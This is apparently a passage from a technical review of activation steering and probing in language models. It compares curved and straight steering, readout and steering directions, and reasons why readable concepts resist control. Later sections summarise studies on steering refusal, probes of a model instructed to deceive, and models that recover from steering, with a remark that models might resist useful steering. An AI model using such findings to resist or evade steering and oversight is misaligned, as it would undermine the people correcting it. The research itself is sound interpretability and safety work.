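A fixed vector also fails to represent "three days later". Adding the vector from Monday to Thursday to a Thursday activation gives (−2.80, 0.87), which is still closest in angle to Thursday but almost three times as far from the centre as Thursday is. A single rotation, however, takes Monday to Thursday and Thursday to Sunday.

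However, the straight path works if we know the starting day and only care about the destination, because it ends exactly at Thursday. Curvature matters more when we need intermediate values, push by the wrong amount, or use one vector on many inputs.

### Straight and curved steering in experiments

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day is four days after Monday. For each task they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations from one answer to another, both in a straight line and along the curve, and recorded the output probabilities at 50 points along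 the way.

Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the values in between, such as Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, probability often jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any of the answers. The jumps may occur because the days in a real model don't lie exactly in a plane. If all seven were at right angles to each other, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would read 0.5 for those two days and zero for the days between them.

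The table gives the distance between the steered output probabilities and those of the model's normal answers, summed along the path, so lower is better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

This comparison is somewhat biased towards the curve, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to activations from normal answers and then scored it by how normal the outputs were. They also chose a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that produced it. These activations followed the curve more closely than they followed a straight line, with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78 across the tasks for the curve and 0.23 to 0.42 for the line. The search didn't use the curve, so this is better evidence that the shape matters.

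Steering in a straight line can also change a property it was not meant to change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 sequences of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match the distribution's average and spread. They then tried to raise the predicted average from 300 to 500 by moving the activations halfway towards those for 700. The predictions centred on 500 but spread out much too widely. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

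*Curveball Steering* (2026) compared curved and straight steering on artificial data lying on spheres of adjustable curvature. The curved method's advantage grew with curvature and, at a given curvature, with the strength of the push.

Wurgaft and colleagues needed to know which answer each activation belonged to and the order of the answers before they could fit a curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed order. The method reliably reached the target answer on four arithmetic tasks, but it had an advantage in producing natural outputs along the way only on tasks with fewer possible answers.

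Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that curvature explains why ordinary steering is often brittle and incoherent. Curvature probably explains some failures, but their language tasks have single-token answers with a known structure. They did not test refusal or flattery, and nobody knows whether those concepts lie on a curve or what shape it would have. AxBench found its high failure rates in free text on hundreds of topics, where wrong labels and impure directions can cause failures without any curvature.

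### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Even a concept that doesn't lie on a curve may have several effective directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) define a concept cone as the set of sums

λ_1 u_1 + … + λ_r u_r,

where no λ is negative, at least one is positive, the u_i are orthogonal unit vectors, and every direction in the set controls the same behaviour. For refusal, they found cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested. A concept may therefore have no single correct steering direction, which fits Braun's finding that quite different vectors could steer the same behaviour about equally well.

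Projecting out a direction v can change the reading along an orthogonal direction u at later layers, even though it leaves that reading unchanged at the layer where we make the edit. Suppose the next layer adds ReLU(⟨v, h⟩) u to the activation h. With v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and h = (2, 0), the next activation is (2, 2). If we first project out v, it is (0, 0), so the reading along u falls from 2 to 0.

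Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in a real model. Removing either of two orthogonal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Because orthogonality doesn't guarantee independence, they call two directions representationally independent only if removing one at every layer leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer, and vice versa. They also found pairs that nearly meet this condition.

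The definition is strict because a cosine also depends on the length of h. Removing v from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which raises the cosine with u from 0.8 to 1 even though the reading along u is still 4. This matters much less in a space of thousands of dimensions, where one direction usually contributes little to an activation's length.

### Information in nonlinear combinations

Some information may depend on combinations of concepts. For example, "surprise" suggests joy with "birthday" but anxiety with "diagnosis". A network can represent this with a weighted sum by giving "surprise and diagnosis" its own direction, whose strength is the product of the two concepts' strengths, z_1 z_2. Such combinations are evidence against the linear picture only if describing activations requires so many of them that a list of concepts is hardly shorter than a list of inputs.

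In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tried to measure their contribution in one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained an SAE with 50,000 latents, then trained a second model to predict the residue, h − ĥ, from the latents' values. The second model had a linear part, which summed the values with learned weights, and a nonlinear part, which used products of pairs of values.

The linear part and the products together reduced the SAE's error by 23%. The linear part made 95.5% of that correction, which a better SAE might have captured by itself. The products made the other 4.5%, so if the parts add, the products removed about 1% of the original error. Claflin also trained all the parts together and measured how much each reduced the distortion that the reconstruction caused in the model's output. The nonlinear part alone reduced it by 8.6%, but adding it to the linear part raised the reduction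 only from 50.9% to 51.9%.

In a behavioural test, Claflin changed one component of the nonlinear part and measured how the probabilities of formal, casual, emotional and neutral words shifted. Formality and emotion interacted in a way their separate effects didn't explain (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because the test covered one component in one layer of one model, and that component was selected from 7,500 for its response to the same contrast. The interventions on circles and counts are much stronger evidence against one direction per concept than these results are against weighted sums.

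## Why a concept that can be read may not be controllable

The direction that reads a concept best is often not the best one for changing it. Part of a good readout cancels interference from other concepts, and adding the readout to an activation also adds that part, which has unwanted effects. Steering with the difference of means avoids this problem, but it can still fail if later layers ignore the concept or respond more strongly to something else.

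### What a good readout subtracts

Suppose the average activations of texts with and without a concept differ by δ = (1, 0), and that within each group of texts, both entries of the activation have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. This happens, for instance, if the strength of a second concept with direction (0.71, 0.71) has variance 1.8 in both groups, and noise adds variance 0.1 in every direction.

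Reading along (1, 0) separates the group averages by 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Reading along b = (1, −0.9) also separates them by 1, because the second entry has the same average in both groups. But the variance of this reading is only

1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19,

which is a standard deviation of 0.44. The groups are now 2.3 standard deviations apart instead of 1, and with normally distributed readings the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95. The second entry alone carries no information about the concept. It helps because it measures the second concept, whose interference b subtracts from the first entry.

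Adding b to an activation at (0, 0), the average for texts without the concept, gives (1, −0.9). The first entry matches the average for texts with the concept, but the second is 0.9 too low. Among texts with the concept whose first entry is average, the second entry has a standard deviation of 0.44, so the result is about two standard deviations below average. Adding δ instead gives (1, 0), the average for texts with the concept.

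In general, the best linear readout for two groups with the same covariance Σ_W is b = Σ_W⁻¹δ, up to scale. LEACE also reads a concept along this direction and subtracts it along δ. To get from the readout back to δ, we can multiply by the covariance of all the activations, Σ_h. If a share p of the texts has the concept, then Σ_h = Σ_W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, and therefore

Σ_h b = (1 + p(1 − p) δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ) δ.

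The term in brackets is a single number, so the result is a multiple of δ. This explains why the two directions differ, but we can't infer from it whether adding δ will change what a model writes.

### Between the best readout and the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between the two extremes, each given by

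w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ.

In the example above, the direction is (1, −0.9/(1 + λ)), which gives (1, −0.9) at λ = 0, (1, −0.45) at λ = 1 and (1, −0.08) at λ = 10. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and if there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ_W has no inverse, so λ must be positive. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a group.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. The truthfulness test used true and false answers to 817 questions and measured how much steering favoured the true answer over the most probable false one. The sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured how much steering favoured words like "great" over words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

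A direction could seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same small side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) on 200 neutral sentences. They tried six strengths per direction and interpolated to estimate the steering effect at that level.

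The table shows where reading and steering worked best. The direction at λ = τ is close to the best readout, and the last two columns give its steering effect as a percentage of the effect of δ.

| Concept and model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ, different texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
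| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means, δ, than the best direction for reading was. The best reading directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. The main experiment used different texts for reading and steering. For instance, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24. With matched texts, the best steering direction was still closer to δ than the best reading direction in every case. The 130% for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker δ, whose effect fell by two thirds when the instruction was removed from the prompt.

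Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten layers per model, and the same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where adding δ had no useful effect either. Their rule allowed the best ranges for reading and steering to overlap, but the ranges were separate in 55 of the 59 cases. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they are far from independent.

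Exactly which direction steers best is much less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better than δ on new reviews. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction clearly steered better than δ only at some layers, or when the researchers rotated the activation instead of adding a vector.

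Most of the pattern can be predicted by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along δ affects behaviour. The effect of another direction, as a fraction of δ's, is then its cosine with δ times the ratio of the largest push the budget allows along it to the largest allowed along δ. Near the best readout, the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along δ, so the predicted effects were 33–63% of δ's. Across the directions tested, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 in each of the six cases. The prediction was too low for intermediate sentiment directions, so components at right angles to δ must sometimes affect behaviour too.

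### Moving probes and pushes to another model

Researchers must also convert readouts and steering directions differently when moving them from one model to another. Suppose model B's activations equal model A's with the first entry doubled. A steering direction of (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B, but a readout of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) to cancel the doubling. In general, if h_B ≈ M h_A and h_A ≈ R h_B, ignoring constant offsets, then a steering direction v becomes Mv and a readout b becomes Rᵀb.

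Sadeghi and Becker fitted these maps on neutral texts and tested every ordered pair of models for both concepts, which gave 12 cases. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the amount by which the target probe's AUROC exceeded 0.5. Transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 cases this percentage was lower than the one for the corresponding probe.

This suggests that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it, but the comparison is rough. AUROC has a ceiling, which makes losses look small. When the researchers measured probes by the distance between the groups in standard deviations, they kept 65–79% and did better in only nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so they may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker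 had set in advance.

### Four explanations beyond geometry

When a readable concept resists steering, at least four explanations remain, each with its own test.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a correlated cue | Vary the cue independently of the concept | The reading follows the cue |
| Later layers don't use the signal | Remove the signal from h | The output hardly changes |
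| A competing mechanism is stronger | Suppress that mechanism and repeat the push | The push starts to work |
| Later processing compensates | Follow the push through later layers and tokens | An effect appears and then fades |

The evidence on these explanations is still limited. The studies of failed steering described below used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and mainly tested one concept each, and most are preprints.

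### Correlated cues

In the workshop paper *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user's request, such as when one asks for JSON, a structured data format, and the other for plain text. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these trials. A covariance-adjusted probe on the last prompt token predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two outcomes) of 97%.

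But a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side had made which request reached 80%, so much of the probe's accuracy could come from recognising kinds of prompt. Comparing a probe with such a classifier is an easy way to check for correlated cues, and the classifier's accuracy is a much harder standard to beat than 50%.

The researchers then steered the model on four conflicts and excluded broken responses when calculating compliance. Without steering, compliance with the system prompt was 13.2%. One direction appeared to raise it to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops, which is why the exclusion mattered. The covariance-adjusted direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised compliance to only 15.6%. The average of four logistic-regression probes, one per conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

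None of the four probes alone worked nearly as well as their average. At a strength where the average gave 39.5%, each probe gave between 11% and 26%. This may be because averaging removes cues specific to one conflict. For example, if each probe has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction, and the remaining parts of the probes are unrelated to each other, averaging four of them raises the cosine to 0.76.

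Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the average on the same four conflicts that the probes came from, so it may not work on others. Even on those four, it had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side. Their steering comparison left out the difference of means, so it confirms that the best separator can steer badly but not that δ would have steered better.

A correlated cue can also create a false link between a reading and behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risk after a loss on a bet or investment that is still open, and less after a final loss. In Gemma 3 4B, an increase of one standard deviation in the reading for "final" went with a wager 84 francs higher. Controlling for subject, amount and other features of the prompt reduced the difference to 5 francs, well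 within the noise.

### Signals that later layers don't use

Unlike the cases above, the steering experiment by Walsh and Barkett used a difference of means, so covariance adjustment can't explain the failure. They computed the direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the prompt with the final outcome had the higher reading along this direction. The figure was 81% for the prompts that asked for a wager or an investment choice.

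They then added the direction at the last token of 648 such prompts. At positive strengths of 50 to 150, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs on a scale of 1 to 1,000. A strength of −50 should have lowered the average wager, but it rose by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength.

Walsh and Barkett think the model's choice of a number most likely depends on other signals. They argue that the pushes weren't too weak, because even a weak push in the opposite direction should have lowered the wagers. But a very weak effect in either direction could disappear in the noise. If they measured readings along a direction of length 1, the strongest push only roughly matched the natural difference of 137 between the two kinds of wager prompt, and only at one token.

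The same kind of steering also had little effect when the model had to label outcomes as open or final. At strength 100, the share it labelled "final" rose from 14.0% to 19.8%, and at −100 it fell to 12.0%. Even without steering, the model's accuracy was close to chance, so it may hardly use this signal for either task.

Removing a signal tests more directly whether later layers use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in Gemma 2 9B, which had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements after being instructed to deceive. They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE twice, once by the inner product of each latent's direction with an existing truth probe, and once by how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the latent's activation. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared in both rankings.

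Removing 16 latents that were near the top of both rankings changed the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random latents changed it on 1%. When the researchers chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared latents changed 12.2% of answers, removing the probe-only latents changed 8.5%, and removing random latents changed 1.0%. In that test, the effect of the probe-only latents was much closer to that of the shared ones.

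Part of the difference arises because the first ranking doesn't account for how active a latent is. A latent contributes ẑ_i⟨b, â_i⟩ to the probe's reading, so one with an inner product of 0.1 and an activation value of 5 contributes ten times as much as one with an inner product of 0.5 and an activation value of 0.1. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 latents by their contributions, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, more than removing 16 shared latents did.

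Projecting out the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so later layers use at least part of what this probe reads. The study therefore shows that a causally relevant probe can also pick up many latents that have little effect on the answer. The latents that do affect the answer may represent a tendency to answer "True" rather than the truth of the statement. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

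### Stronger competing mechanisms

When someone asks Gemma 2 2B for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, the model usually invents an answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 such questions with 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. But adding the difference between the two sets' mean activations made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers.

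Galeone and colleagues got better results with a direction based on output words. They averaged the output directions of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident openings such as "The". Adding this direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on the real questions.

They attribute the original failure to a stronger mechanism that copies the name from the question. Near the end of the network, the model predicted "Nor" as the next token with a probability of about 99%. Removing the cautious-word component from the activation barely changed this prediction. The rest of the activation was also about 12 times as large as that component, but this ratio is weak evidence because any single direction is usually a small part of an activation with 2,304 dimensions, and the ratio was even higher for real things.

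A proper test of this explanation would suppress the copying and repeat the push. In the closest result to such a test, removing the output of all attention layers from layer 17 onwards raised refusals from 60% to 75% and lowered correct answers to real questions from 100% to 95%. This result fits the explanation because attention can copy words from the prompt, but removing attention also disrupts much else.

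Galeone and colleagues also report that the cosine between their cautious-word direction and a refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they tested. This similarity may largely reflect their choice of words, although they interpret it as a common property of the models. Both directions promote "I" and penalize "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the output directions of all the words were orthogonal and equally long, these three shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

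The cosine doesn't predict how well steering works either, as Galeone and colleagues point out. When the model wrote JSON, adding a direction based on output words removed unwanted formatting marks from every response, and the same direction also detected the marks. Yet this direction was nearly orthogonal to the difference of means between responses with and without the marks.

Galeone and colleagues tilted the cautious-word direction 15 degrees towards refusal and compared steering along it with no steering. On new questions, steering raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. This comparison doesn't show that the tilt helped. In an earlier trial on 20 invented names, the tilted direction produced 90% refusals and the original 85%, a difference of one question.

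Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a related concept, "unknown". They asked each of three models 4,000 factual questions, six times each. They then took the difference of means between the questions a model never answered correctly and those it answered correctly at least once. In most cases where a model was never correct, it had declined to answer, so this direction probably reflects its tendency to decline as much as its lack of knowledge.

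Steering along this direction raised the share of "I don't know" responses much more for wrong answers that varied from one attempt to the next than for wrong answers that the model gave consistently. The share rose by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma for the inconsistent answers, and by 5, 4 and 2 points for the consistent ones. This is what we would expect if steering competes with other influences on the answer. Random steering also affected the inconsistent answers more, but by at most 9 points.

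For this concept, the readout steered about as well as the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma. The two directions can also be used together. Steering only the questions that the probe flagged raised "I don't know" responses to inconsistent errors by 29 points in Llama, compared with 25 points for steering every question at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. The increases were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 points in Gemma.

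### Recovery after a push

Later layers can suppress a small push before it reaches the output, as in the experiments on activation plateaus. A large model can also recover several sentences later, while the push is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2026).

Researchers asked five models to explain 38 everyday and technical topics while steering them at every token with an SAE latent unrelated to the topic. They set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. In one case, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions while it explained probability. It wrote about standing and sitting, added "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judging model gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

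With steering, Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their answers this way in less than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 responses without steering.

The restarts seem to depend mainly on the text already written, because they also occurred when McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic beginning. The unsteered model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. With steering, the model restarted in only 2–3% of cases and about half of those attempts succeeded, so steering made recovery harder.

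The model's own text after a restart also kept later text on topic better than other on-topic text of the same length. Compared with steered responses that had neither kind of text, the model's own text improved the score 2.1 times as much as the other text did, so the presence of recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement.

Some internal signals also contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents whose activity differed between matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting them to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random latents did not reduce it. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track raised the rate to 31.7%.

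Explicit recovery was too rare to explain most steering failures, and it occurred only within a narrow range of steering strengths. But the count includes only responses that openly start again, so it misses any silent correction. Larger models might also resist useful steering, such as a push away from harmful behaviour.

### Control over the output language

In the preprint *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found that steering can work very well for a readable concept, the language of a model's answer. The experiments used two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each layer, Srivastav found the directions along which the activations of English and Chinese sentences varied most, then chose the one that best separated the languages.

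At layer 18 of Qwen, a push of five times the average difference between the languages raised the share of Chinese characters in answers to English prompts from zero to 99.4%. Random pushes of the same size raised it to 2.7%. A push of twice the average difference in the other direction reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.3%. Steering between English and Spanish also worked, so the effect wasn't just a change of script.

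Language may be easier to control because it affects nearly every word of an answer, so later layers have to use it. The method also selects directions with high variance, whereas a covariance-adjusted readout tends to give them little weight. And the pushes were several times as large as the natural difference between the languages, unlike those in the wager experiment.

The best layers for changing the language depended on the model and the language pair. Around layer 12, Qwen was harder to switch from English to Chinese than from Chinese to English. Adding the language direction at the last layer changed the language easily but often produced repetitive text. Removing the direction was less effective than adding it. Removing it at Qwen's early and middle layers left Chinese answers in Chinese, and removing it at the last layer still left 17.6% of the characters in Chinese. Other directions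 probably carry language information too.

Srivastav describes the steered text as preserving meaning, and in one example a refusal in Spanish became a refusal in English. However, the main measures cover only language, repetition and variety, not meaning. In another example, Qwen correctly answered in Chinese that Bob Dylan won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but after steering it answered in English that he had not.
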